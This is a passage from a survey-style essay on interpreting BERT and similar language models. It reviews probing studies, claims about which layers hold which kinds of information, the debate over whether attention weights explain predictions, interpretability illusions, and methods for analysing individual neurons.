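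Belinkov groups perturbed masking with other parameter-free methods, such as comparing similarities among a model's vectors with similarities among syntax trees. These methods avoid the question of what the probe has learned, though he notes that the parsing algorithm adds some complexity.

### Categories without fine-grained labels

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, kept a trained probe but gave it much less information. The probe learns only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and has to sort the positive cases into categories of its own:

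P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ_i e^(W_i x))

x is the phrase's vector, each W_i is a set of weights for one hidden category, and σ converts the result into a probability. With one category this is ordinary logistic regression. Michael and colleagues allowed 32, and added terms to the training objective that encourage the probe to use many categories overall but assign each phrase clearly to one.

They compared the resulting groups with standard entity types, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. ELMo's vectors produced a clear category of people (0.81, against 0.48 for BERT), and BERT's produced one of dates (0.70, against 0.38 for ELMo). Events, laws and languages scored 0.03 or less with both. Both models' vectors also separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones, which the annotation does not do. For semantic roles, the probe found the equivalent of 18.7 evenly used categories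 in BERT, against 8.7 in PropBank. It split PropBank's main roles into finer ones, which makes sense because their meaning varies with the verb.

Agreement with a known category is strong evidence here, because nobody gave the probe that category. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that failure to find a known category means little. They also used annotation indirectly, choosing the strength of the added training terms by how well the probe's categories matched the standard labels in preliminary tests.

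Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered BERT's vectors before labelling them, much as Elman had done with his small network in 1990. They grouped the vectors for about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters per layer. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one held decimals used for sums of money. Another grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", a sign of social bias that a part-of-speech probe would not reveal.

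Dalvi and colleagues then compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing annotation schemes, counting a match when 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and no other scheme reached 10%. When they used nine broad parts of speech instead of the detailed set, the part-of-speech matches rose to 50%.

These results show how much a fixed label set can miss, but they are weaker evidence about grammar. Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 were about meaning and only one was syntactic. Dalvi and colleagues had removed function words such as "from" and "the" before clustering, which took out much of what might have formed syntactic clusters. The standard for a "meaningful" cluster was also generous, since a shared word ending was enough.

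### Yardstick or bias

The case for annotation is that it gives researchers something definite to measure against. Linguists have documented the schemes in detail, so when two schemes give different results, as in Kuznetsov and Gurevych's experiment, researchers can work out why. Dalvi and colleagues object that choosing the concepts in advance introduces human bias and gives a narrow view of what a model has learned. Kulmizev and colleagues, who used annotation themselves, warn against mistaking a theory-driven scheme for scientific fact.

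The bias is real, but the alternatives still need an external standard. Wu and colleagues scored their trees against UD, Michael and colleagues scored their categories against standard labels, and Dalvi and colleagues needed people to label the clusters. *ConceptX* (2022) reduces that human work by automatically matching clusters to existing linguistic categories, so it relies on the old schemes again. It seems best to probe with at least two formalisms and treat a result as a fact about the model only if it holds for all of them.

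In 2019, Belinkov and Glass recorded the linguistic property each study examined, but their table has no column for the annotation scheme. By 2022, Belinkov listed the need for predefined properties as a limitation of probing, saying that it ties researchers to existing datasets, often in English, and to properties they already expect to matter. He described Michael and colleagues' work as an isolated effort to get around this limitation. He did not discuss disagreement between formalisms, and his review cites neither Kuznetsov and Gurevych nor Kulmizev and colleagues.

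Later researchers have developed both approaches. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses Dalvi and colleagues' clustering procedure to explain individual predictions. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the structural probe. It points out that squared distances cannot represent a link's type and direction as well as its presence, and introduces the Polar Probe, which recovers labelled and directed trees. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studies both probes on newer models.

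This answers Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's complaint about reduced trees but makes the choice of formalism matter more, since UD and SUD disagree more often about the direction of a link than about which words are linked. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses structural probes to trace how syntactic structure builds up from layer to layer. Its targets are again distances in an annotated dependency tree, so the layer at which a structure seems to appear could change with the annotation scheme, as it did for semantic roles.

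## How the BERTology primer combined its evidence

Rogers and colleagues combined more than 150 studies of BERT that used different probes, annotation schemes and versions of the model. They summarized the findings in short claims, many in bold type, without averaging the results or rating the studies for quality. They cited the studies behind each claim and often added a sentence of doubt in ordinary type. Someone who reads only the bold type will get a more confident picture of BERT than the text supports.

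| Claim | Evidence | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| BERT takes subject-verb agreement into account | It fills in the right verb form, even in meaningless sentences | It makes the same predictions when someone shuffles the words or removes the subject |
| BERT has some knowledge of semantic roles | It rates "to tip a chef" above "to tip a robin" but below "to tip a waiter" | Fewer studies had tested meaning than syntax |
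| BERT represents numbers poorly | It fails on numbers unlike those in its training data | Part of the problem is that BERT splits similar numbers into very different pieces |
| For some types of fact, BERT competes with methods that use a knowledge base | It completes sentences such as "Cats like to chase ___" | Some successes come from stereotypes, such as guessing that anyone with an Italian-sounding name is Italian |
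| Syntax is most prominent in the middle layers | Several kinds of test give their best results there | Studies disagree about parts of speech and short phrases |

The findings in the first row conflict. If BERT has learned about subjects and verbs, it is odd that removing the subject doesn't change its predictions. Rogers and colleagues offer two explanations: BERT has learned syntax incompletely, or it doesn't need what it has learned for its tasks. They prefer the second because another team found that extra training in parsing made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. But the training would also make little difference if BERT had already learned all the syntax it needed and was using it, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

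### Word order, syntax and the top layers

The primer's most influential claims are about where BERT stores each kind of information. It places word order in the lowest layers, mainly because of an experiment by Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) in *Open Sesame*. They trained a simple classifier to identify the nth word of a sentence, for n from 2 to 9, given one word's vector at a time. In BERT base, the classifier was almost perfect on layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 onwards its accuracy dropped sharply for the later positions. This pattern is partly due to BERT's design, since the model receives each word's position with the input and no layer can add to that information.

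Another classifier had to find the main auxiliary verb. It was trained on sentences where this was always the first auxiliary, such as "the cat will sleep", and tested on sentences where it never was, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep". On layers 4 to 11 of BERT base, it still found the main auxiliary almost every time, so the grammatical role was easier to learn from the vectors than the simple rule "first auxiliary". The results for subjects were less consistent. With BERT base, the classifier found "bee" in "the queen bee can sting" but did poorly on "the queen's bee can sting". With BERT large, it did worse than chance even on the first kind of sentence, which Lin and colleagues could not explain.

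Rogers and colleagues see a wide consensus that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe worked best on layers 6 to 9 of BERT base and 14 to 19 of BERT large, and Yoav Goldberg found that performance on subject-verb agreement was best around layers 8 and 9.

"Word order" can mean a word's position or whether the words are in the right order. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained classifiers for ten properties on every layer of BERT base. The classifier for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped was near chance on layer 1 (50.3%) and most accurate on layer 9 (87.0%). A word's position is easiest to decode near the bottom of the network, while a mistake in the order is easiest to decode much higher up. Part of this gap may arise because Jawahar and colleagues used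 the vector of a special token at the start of the input, and little information about the sentence can have reached that token by layer 1.

The primer describes the final layers as the most task-specific. Fine-tuning changes them the most, and restoring the lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT to their original values does little damage to its performance. Before fine-tuning, BERT's main task is predicting hidden words, so the top layers should specialise in that and lose other information.

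In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes for seventeen tasks on single layers of several models. They found that BERT large's accuracy on parts of speech fell from 96.7% on layer 13 to 92.6% on layer 24, which was about the same as on layer 1. They used only versions of ELMo, whose training code was available, to test whether later layers specialise in predicting words. In the version built from a Transformer, the top layer predicted words best, but the layers below it did not improve steadily.

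### Two answers about parts of speech and chunks

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared BERT with older language software that worked in stages, first labelling parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, finding names, assigning semantic roles and finally resolving coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). They reported that information for these tasks appears in BERT in the same order, with parts of speech in the lowest layers. But Liu and colleagues got their best results for parts of speech and chunks (short phrases such as "the letters") in the middle layers.

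Rogers and colleagues report the conflict and point out that the studies used different sets of tasks, but they don't explain it further. The studies' different measures probably explain more of the conflict than the different tasks do.

Tenney and colleagues gave their probes the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text and asked for a label. For each of eight tasks, they trained a series of probes. The first saw only layer 0, the input embeddings. The next saw layers 0 and 1, the one after that saw layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top layer. The gain from layer ℓ is the improvement it brings:

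Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1))

P(ℓ) is the probe that sees every layer up to ℓ. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

E = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If most of the improvement comes in layers 1 and 2, the expected layer is low, even if layer 7 has the best vectors for the task. Liu and colleagues looked at one layer at a time, so they would report layer 7.

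The calculation below applies the expected-layer formula to their scores for BERT base to show how much this matters. It assumes that a probe with access to several layers does exactly as well as a probe on the best of those layers.

| Task | Score on layer 0 | Best score | Best layer | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 89.99 | 96.95 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Chunks | 69.86 | 92.64 | 7 | 2.4 |
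| Syntactic dependency labels | 83.47 | 95.90 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Named entities | 53.50 | 82.71 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Semantic dependency labels | 80.35 | 93.18 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Coreference | 74.93 | 76.88 | 11 | 4.7 |

Parts of speech fall at layer 6 by one measure and near layer 2 by the other, although both measures use the same scores. The order of the tasks is almost identical under both, and it matches the order of the traditional NLP pipeline. The two teams disagree mainly about what it means for a task to belong to a layer. Coreference is the weakest case, because its best score is only two points above the score for the input embeddings.

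Tenney and colleagues found a similar gap within their study. Besides the gains, they recorded learned layer weights, as Kuznetsov and Gurevych later did for semantic roles. In BERT large, the gains were mostly highest in layers 1 to 7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics. With the input embeddings alone, a probe got 89% of the parts of speech right.

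Chunking was not among Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, and the nearest task was labelling phrases of any length. Jawahar and colleagues did study chunks, using the same dataset as Liu and colleagues, but reached the opposite conclusion, that lower layers represent them best.

"What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?" tested for chunks by clustering vectors instead of training a probe. It combined the vectors of the first and last word in each of 3,000 chunks and 500 other stretches of text, sorted the results into ten clusters, and compared these with the chunk types. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. Clusters depend on whatever differs most between the vectors, while a linear probe can use a few helpful directions and ignore the rest. Chunks could therefore become easier for a probe to find even as they account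 for less of the overall difference between vectors.

### Semantic features in the higher layers

Jawahar and colleagues concluded from their ten classifiers that BERT's lowest layers hold surface properties such as sentence length, its middle layers syntax, and its highest layers meaning. This is the best-known version of the claim about layers. Rogers and colleagues checked this conclusion against the results Jawahar and colleagues reported and called it surprising.

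| Property | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy on layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Presence of particular words | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
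| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Only the last of the five semantic properties is easiest to decode at the top of the network. Decoding scores for three of the others fall by three to five points by layer 12. Subject number and object number peak on the same layers as two of the syntactic properties, and it is debatable whether they are semantic at all, since other researchers use subject number to test grammar. The surface features peak early, so the part of the claim about the lower layers holds up better.

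Jawahar and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights. In identifying whether a sentence's object was singular or plural, the trained model was most accurate at layer 7, but its lead over the random model was largest at layer 1, at 26.3 points.

Tenney and colleagues found that syntactic information is concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information is spread over nearly the whole network. Rogers and colleagues consider that spread unsurprising, since meaning affects all of language, but ask what BERT then gains from having more layers.

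### Later tests of the pipeline

Even in the original study, the pipeline order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. Tenney and colleagues' conference poster shows that the probes had identified it as the thing being "smoked" by layer 2 or 3, and that its label changed from place to organisation (the sports team) over layers 3 to 7. The probes therefore identified its semantic role, which should come late in the pipeline, before they correctly labelled it as an organisation.

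In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) asked whether the order depends on the tasks or on the distances between words in the test data. They repeated the experiment on BERT base with all eight tasks except parts of speech and reproduced the earlier results. Then they grouped the examples by context length, the length of the text span each example involves.

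Slobodkin and colleagues found that names had a higher expected layer than dependencies in BERT in every range of lengths, but the order flipped when they compared names of length 3 to 5 with dependencies of length 9 or more. To see how this can happen, suppose that the expected layer is 3 for short dependencies and 6 for long ones, and 4 for short names and 7 for long ones. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if a dataset has only long dependencies and short names, its averages are 6 and 4, and dependencies seem to come later.

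By choosing the lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. The published order therefore depends partly on the datasets, though this doesn't make it arbitrary, since seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders. Distance has the same effect on subject-verb agreement. In Jawahar and colleagues' tests, layer 8 did best when up to two misleading nouns stood between subject and verb, and layer 9 did best when there were three or four.

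Other researchers tested more properties and used other probes. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) used 68 probing tasks and found that their order in BERT does not necessarily follow the traditional levels of linguistic analysis. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both original studies and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation was not conclusive. The simple version continued to circulate, and the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes the order of surface, syntactic and semantic features as confirmed.

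Researchers still study newer models layer by layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), a study of sentiment, cites both original studies and the primer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) covers 25 models and six languages. It uses linear and small non-linear classifiers to predict a word's identity (shared by "walk" and "walked") and its inflection (shared by "walked" and "jumped"). Linear classifiers decoded word identity best in the early layers, and non-linear ones had a growing advantage in later layers. Inflection was about equally easy to decode in all layers, so it has no particular place in a pipeline.

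The evidence suggests that information about individual words is easy to decode from BERT's early layers, that many syntactic properties are easiest to decode from the middle layers, and that the top layers lose some of both kinds of information. It does not show that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before it starts the next.

### Names that change the answer

Rogers and colleagues compared probing and behavioral evidence on named entities. Probes recover the type of a name from BERT's vectors with high accuracy. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found in 2020 that replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of the predictions. In "Maria thanked Anna because she had helped", for example, "she" should refer to the second person whatever the names are. Rogers and colleagues interpreted this result as a sign that BERT has no generic idea of a named entity.

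The two results are compatible. An entity probe only has to recognise "Maria" as a person. The same vector can also contain much about "Maria" in particular, and a coreference system may use that instead of the general category. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can treat members of a category differently even when a probe can decode the category, but weaker evidence that BERT lacks the category. The 85% figure counts changed predictions, some of which may have changed from wrong to right. BERT also has to learn coreference through additional training, which may have caused part of the problem.

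The probing scores are also weaker than the contrast suggests. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the location of each name, so it only had to predict the type. Liu and colleagues had the probe find the names as well, classifying one word at a time, and listed the task among their failures. In that test, the best layer of BERT base scored 82.7, compared with 91.4 for the best earlier system without pretraining.

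### Pruning as a way to analyse a model

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster. BERT still works well after heavy pruning. The primer cites one study that reduced most layers to a single attention head with little loss in performance, and another that removed 30 to 40% of the weights with no effect on later tasks. Disabling some heads even improved results.

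Rogers and colleagues describe how researchers can use pruning to analyze a network. If a pruned network still performs well, the remaining parts are presumably the useful ones, and finding out what they do may explain the whole network. Researchers can also test whether BERT uses the knowledge its heads seem to encode. For example, some heads seem to encode relations from FrameNet, but if disabling them doesn't hurt performance, that suggests BERT doesn't use that knowledge.

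Two studies of the heads that survive pruning reached different results. Voita and colleagues (2019) identified what each head did in a translation Transformer, then pruned the network and found that syntactic heads and heads that track position were the last to be pruned. Prasanna and colleagues (2020) scored BERT's heads by importance, pruned the less important ones, and then examined the rest. They found that heads with potentially linguistic patterns were not the only survivors.

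Rogers and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the models and methods differ. They don't side with Prasanna's team, although Rogers and Rumshisky were both members of it. Even before pruning, Voita and colleagues classed most heads as syntactic, while Prasanna and colleagues found no potentially linguistic pattern in most of theirs. Pruning can't resolve that difference, which may come from the models or from how each team decided that a head was linguistic.

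Redundancy is a problem for the method. If two heads both link verbs to their objects, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still links them. A researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model needs neither. The primer gives a similar warning, and adds that some knowledge may be spread across the network instead of being in particular heads. Both points weaken its own example of the FrameNet heads.

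### Four research directions

Rogers and colleagues wrote that there were still more questions than answers about how BERT works, and proposed four directions for research. One was to build benchmarks that require verbal reasoning, because BERT had often done well on existing ones by exploiting shortcuts in the data. They doubted that many researchers would do this while the field valued new datasets less than new models. A second was to test the full range of linguistic competence, and they saw the CheckList method as a first step.

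Another direction was to teach models to reason with the facts they have. BERT could tell that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it could not infer that a house is bigger than a person. Models have changed most in this direction since 2020. Developers now train language models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and the models no longer have difficulty with inferences like this one.

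The remaining proposal was to learn what a model uses when it makes a prediction. Rogers and colleagues noted that far fewer papers had studied this than had probed for what BERT "knows", and they named amnesic probing, feature importance and pruning as promising methods. Probes had supplied much of the evidence in their survey, but none of their four proposals was for more of the usual probing.

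## Visualization and the reading of attention weights

Some of the evidence about BERT's heads came from pictures of their attention weights, which researchers can read without training a probe. In 2019, Belinkov and Glass grouped such pictures with three other kinds of visualization.

| Picture | Numbers behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation heatmap | One neuron's value at each word, often blue for negative and red for positive | A neuron that tracks a word's position in the sentence |
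| Attention alignment | An attention weight for every pair of words | A grid that matches English words with their French translations |
| Saliency map | A score for each input word's effect on the output | "Kind" shaded darkest in a sentence marked as positive |
| Cluster plot | Distances between vectors | Elman's groups of nouns and verbs |

The alignment grid comes from a 2014 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced attention for translation. The largest attention weights mostly run along the diagonal, but their order reverses at "European Economic Area" because French puts the noun first.

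In a Transformer, the weight that word i gives to word j is

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

where s_ij is the scaled query-key score for the two words. Take the sentence "Letters were kind" and suppose that the scores for "were" are 2 with "letters", 0 with itself and 1 with "kind". The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. These three numbers form one row of the heatmap, with the darkest cell under "letters". BERT base produces 144 of these grids for every sentence, one per head.

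### Stripes, diagonals and syntactic heads

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted BERT's grids of attention weights into five patterns. Vertical stripes appear when every word attends to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each passage. Diagonals show attention to the previous or next word. A third pattern mixes stripes and diagonals, and a fourth consists of blocks, where words attend within their own sentence. The fifth, "heterogeneous", covers grids without a fixed structure.

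They labelled about 400 grids by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and applied it to BERT models fine-tuned for seven tasks. They thought the heterogeneous pattern was the most likely to reflect linguistic features. Its share ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on pairs of questions from Quora. Rogers and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the study, later wrote that fewer than half of the heads show this pattern, which is wrong for the Quora questions. The shares are only upper limits on how many grids reflect linguistic features, since an irregular grid may have nothing to do with language.

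Diagonal attention patterns are also hard to interpret. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates they found were diagonal. English often puts related words side by side, so a head that always attends to the next word will often seem to link words by grammar.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) added a baseline in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They treated the word that a head weighted most as that head's prediction, then compared the best head for each relation with the best rule that picks a word a fixed distance away, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

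| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" to "lawyer" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "book" to "bought" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | "from" to "lawyer" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | "lawyer" to "bought" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "tax" to "lawyer" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The accuracy of the attention head for direct objects is hard to explain by word distance alone, but the one for noun modifiers was no more accurate than choosing the next word. No single attention head recovered anything close to a whole syntax tree. A small probe that combined all the attention heads' weights with static word vectors found the correct syntactic head for 77% of words, compared with 58% for a network that used static vectors and distances. Another attention head, in layer 5, linked expressions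 to earlier mentions of the same thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

### Attention to separators

Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This token occurs twice in a segment of up to 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it about 1/64 of the total.

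"What Does BERT Look At?" suggested that heads use the separator token as a "no-op", a place to put attention when a head's function doesn't apply. A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the sentence is relevant. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators also had little effect on BERT's word predictions.

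Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed how a large weight can have such a small effect. A head's output for word i is

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the value vector of word j after the head's final transformation. The size of word j's contribution is therefore the length of α_ij f(x_j), and a heatmap shows only α_ij. In the example above, suppose that f(x) has length 0.5 for "letters" and 3 for "kind". Their contributions to "were" are then about 0.3 and 0.7, although the heatmap has its darkest cell under "letters".

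In BERT, the vectors for separators tended to be short where their attention weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so separators contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors, but their weights were not systematically lower.

Kobayashi and colleagues then extracted word alignments from a German-to-English Transformer. Using the lengths instead of the weights lowered the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. The choice of which word to match to each row of the grid made a larger difference. Each row represents a step at which the decoder has just received one word and is about to produce the next. With the ordinary weights, matching rows to the word just received instead of the next one lowered the error from 47.7% to 29.8%. A researcher who matched the rows to the wrong word would conclude that the model aligns words badly. Lengths are also limited because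 they ignore direction, so they don't show when two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out.

### Is attention an explanation?

People often read an attention heatmap as showing which words caused a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on recurrent networks with one attention layer, in tasks such as classifying film reviews and hospital records. They argued that if the reading is right, attention should be consistent with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

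The agreement test compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention and one by gradient (how fast the output changes with the word), using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In a simpler network, which processed each word separately before attention, the average was about 0.65 for both.

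In the second test, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste" and the alternative on "was", yet the network gave the same score. Even shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words apparently determined the prediction.

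*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that Kendall's τ is often misleading here, because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged the problem, but pointed out that gradients and the effect of leaving a word out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Noise alone would probably have lowered the agreement between those two measures too.

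In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention, asking only whether the weights identified the most important inputs to the attention layer. In recurrent networks, these inputs already contain information from neighbouring words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than erasing a random one, but for 84% to 90% of the texts, neither changed it.

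They then erased inputs in order of importance until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. In every network that mixed context into its word vectors, ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This suggests the same cause as in Jain and Wallace's results, which is that a weight on the position of "waste" applies to a vector that also contains information about other words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this, finding that attention correlates more strongly with the importance of these intermediate vectors than with the importance of the input words.

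### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the agreement test but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the new weights. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

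They proposed four tests of their own:

1. Fix all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets, this barely lowered performance, so those datasets could say little about attention.
2. Retrain the network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less impressive.
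3. Give the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word without context, and see whether they help it.
4. Train a whole network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention.

The fourth test used the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

TVD is the difference between the predictions of the new network (a) and the original (b), KL is the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards differences in attention. Such networks existed for all four remaining datasets, and they classified texts about as well as the originals. For a similar change in predictions, their attention weights usually differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's weights had.

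The third test then compared the two sets of weights as guides for the simpler model. Its scores (F1, where 1 is perfect) were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
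| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something meaningful about which words matter. That is fair as a claim about the task, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on those words. The imitating network classified whole film reviews as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902), even though its attention was a worse guide than equal weights, presumably because the vectors it attended to contained information from elsewhere in the review. If so, the result supports Jain and Wallace's warning that a heatmap may not show which words a recurrent network used.

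Part of the dispute is over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that their own results should worry anyone who expects faithful ones. Clark and colleagues instead wanted to know what BERT had learned, so an attention head that follows direct objects interested them even if no later task used it.

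The critics have the better case on using attention to explain single predictions, at least for recurrent classifiers. None of the three studies tested a Transformer with many layers and heads. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers worried about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed.

### Judging a picture

Belinkov and Glass complained that researchers found visualizations hard to evaluate and often offered only qualitative examples. They knew of a few exceptions, including a study in which Singh and colleagues showed people two hierarchical groupings of an input's words and asked which they trusted more. Rogers and colleagues added that the examples were often cherry-picked and that nobody should treat them as definitive evidence. Asking people which visualization they trust is better than showing one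 good example, but it mostly tests whether the visualization is plausible.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how convincing a false pattern can be. They studied lists of the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron, which are often used alongside heatmaps. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out or handling objects. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the dataset.

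Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, but also for 82% of 33 random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. For sentences drawn at random, they did so 14% of the time. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a group of related sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group changes with the dataset. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Random directions seem an equally useful control, since they show how often annotators would find a pattern for a neuron with no special meaning.

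Researchers later applied the phrase "interpretability illusion" to methods that change a model's internal state. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some of these methods could produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even good explanations could count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

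Some researchers still offer attention as an explanation but now test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the dispute over this practice, highlights the sentences of a legal case that received the most attention, and removes those sentences to see whether the predictions change.

Two studies compared attention with language models' behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the word was strong, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it complied. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's run. Only one affected behaviour, and it was not the one that received the most attention.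 Both studies averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, so they could have missed a single head that influenced the behaviour, like the specialised ones that Clark and colleagues found in BERT.

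## Interpreting individual neurons

If a probe predicts from BERT's 768 numbers for "letters" that the word is plural, its accuracy doesn't show whether the information is in one neuron or spread over hundreds. Sajjad and colleagues separated neuron analysis from the study of whole representations for this reason. Neuron analysis also had practical motives, since someone who knows which neurons matter might change a model's output by altering a few of them, or save computation by dropping the rest.

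They describe three objectives: ranking the neurons for a given concept, finding the concepts for a given neuron, and finding neurons that carry similar information. The survey's five classes of method compare as follows on its seven attributes:

| Method | Scope | Input | Output | Scalability | Needs a person | Needs labels | Tied to predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization | One example | Neuron | Concept | Low | Yes | No | No |
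| Corpus-based: top-activating examples | Corpus | Neuron | Concept | Low | Yes | No | No |
| Corpus-based: overlap with a concept | Corpus | Concept | Neurons | High | No | Yes | No |
| Probing-based: linear and Gaussian | Corpus | Concept | Neurons | High | No | Yes | No |
| Causation-based: ablation | Both | Concept or class | Neurons | Medium | No | No | Yes |
| Causation-based: knowledge attribution | One example | Concept or class | Neurons | High | No | No | Yes |
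| Miscellaneous: clustering | Corpus | Neurons | Neurons | High | Yes | No | No |

### Matching neurons to concepts

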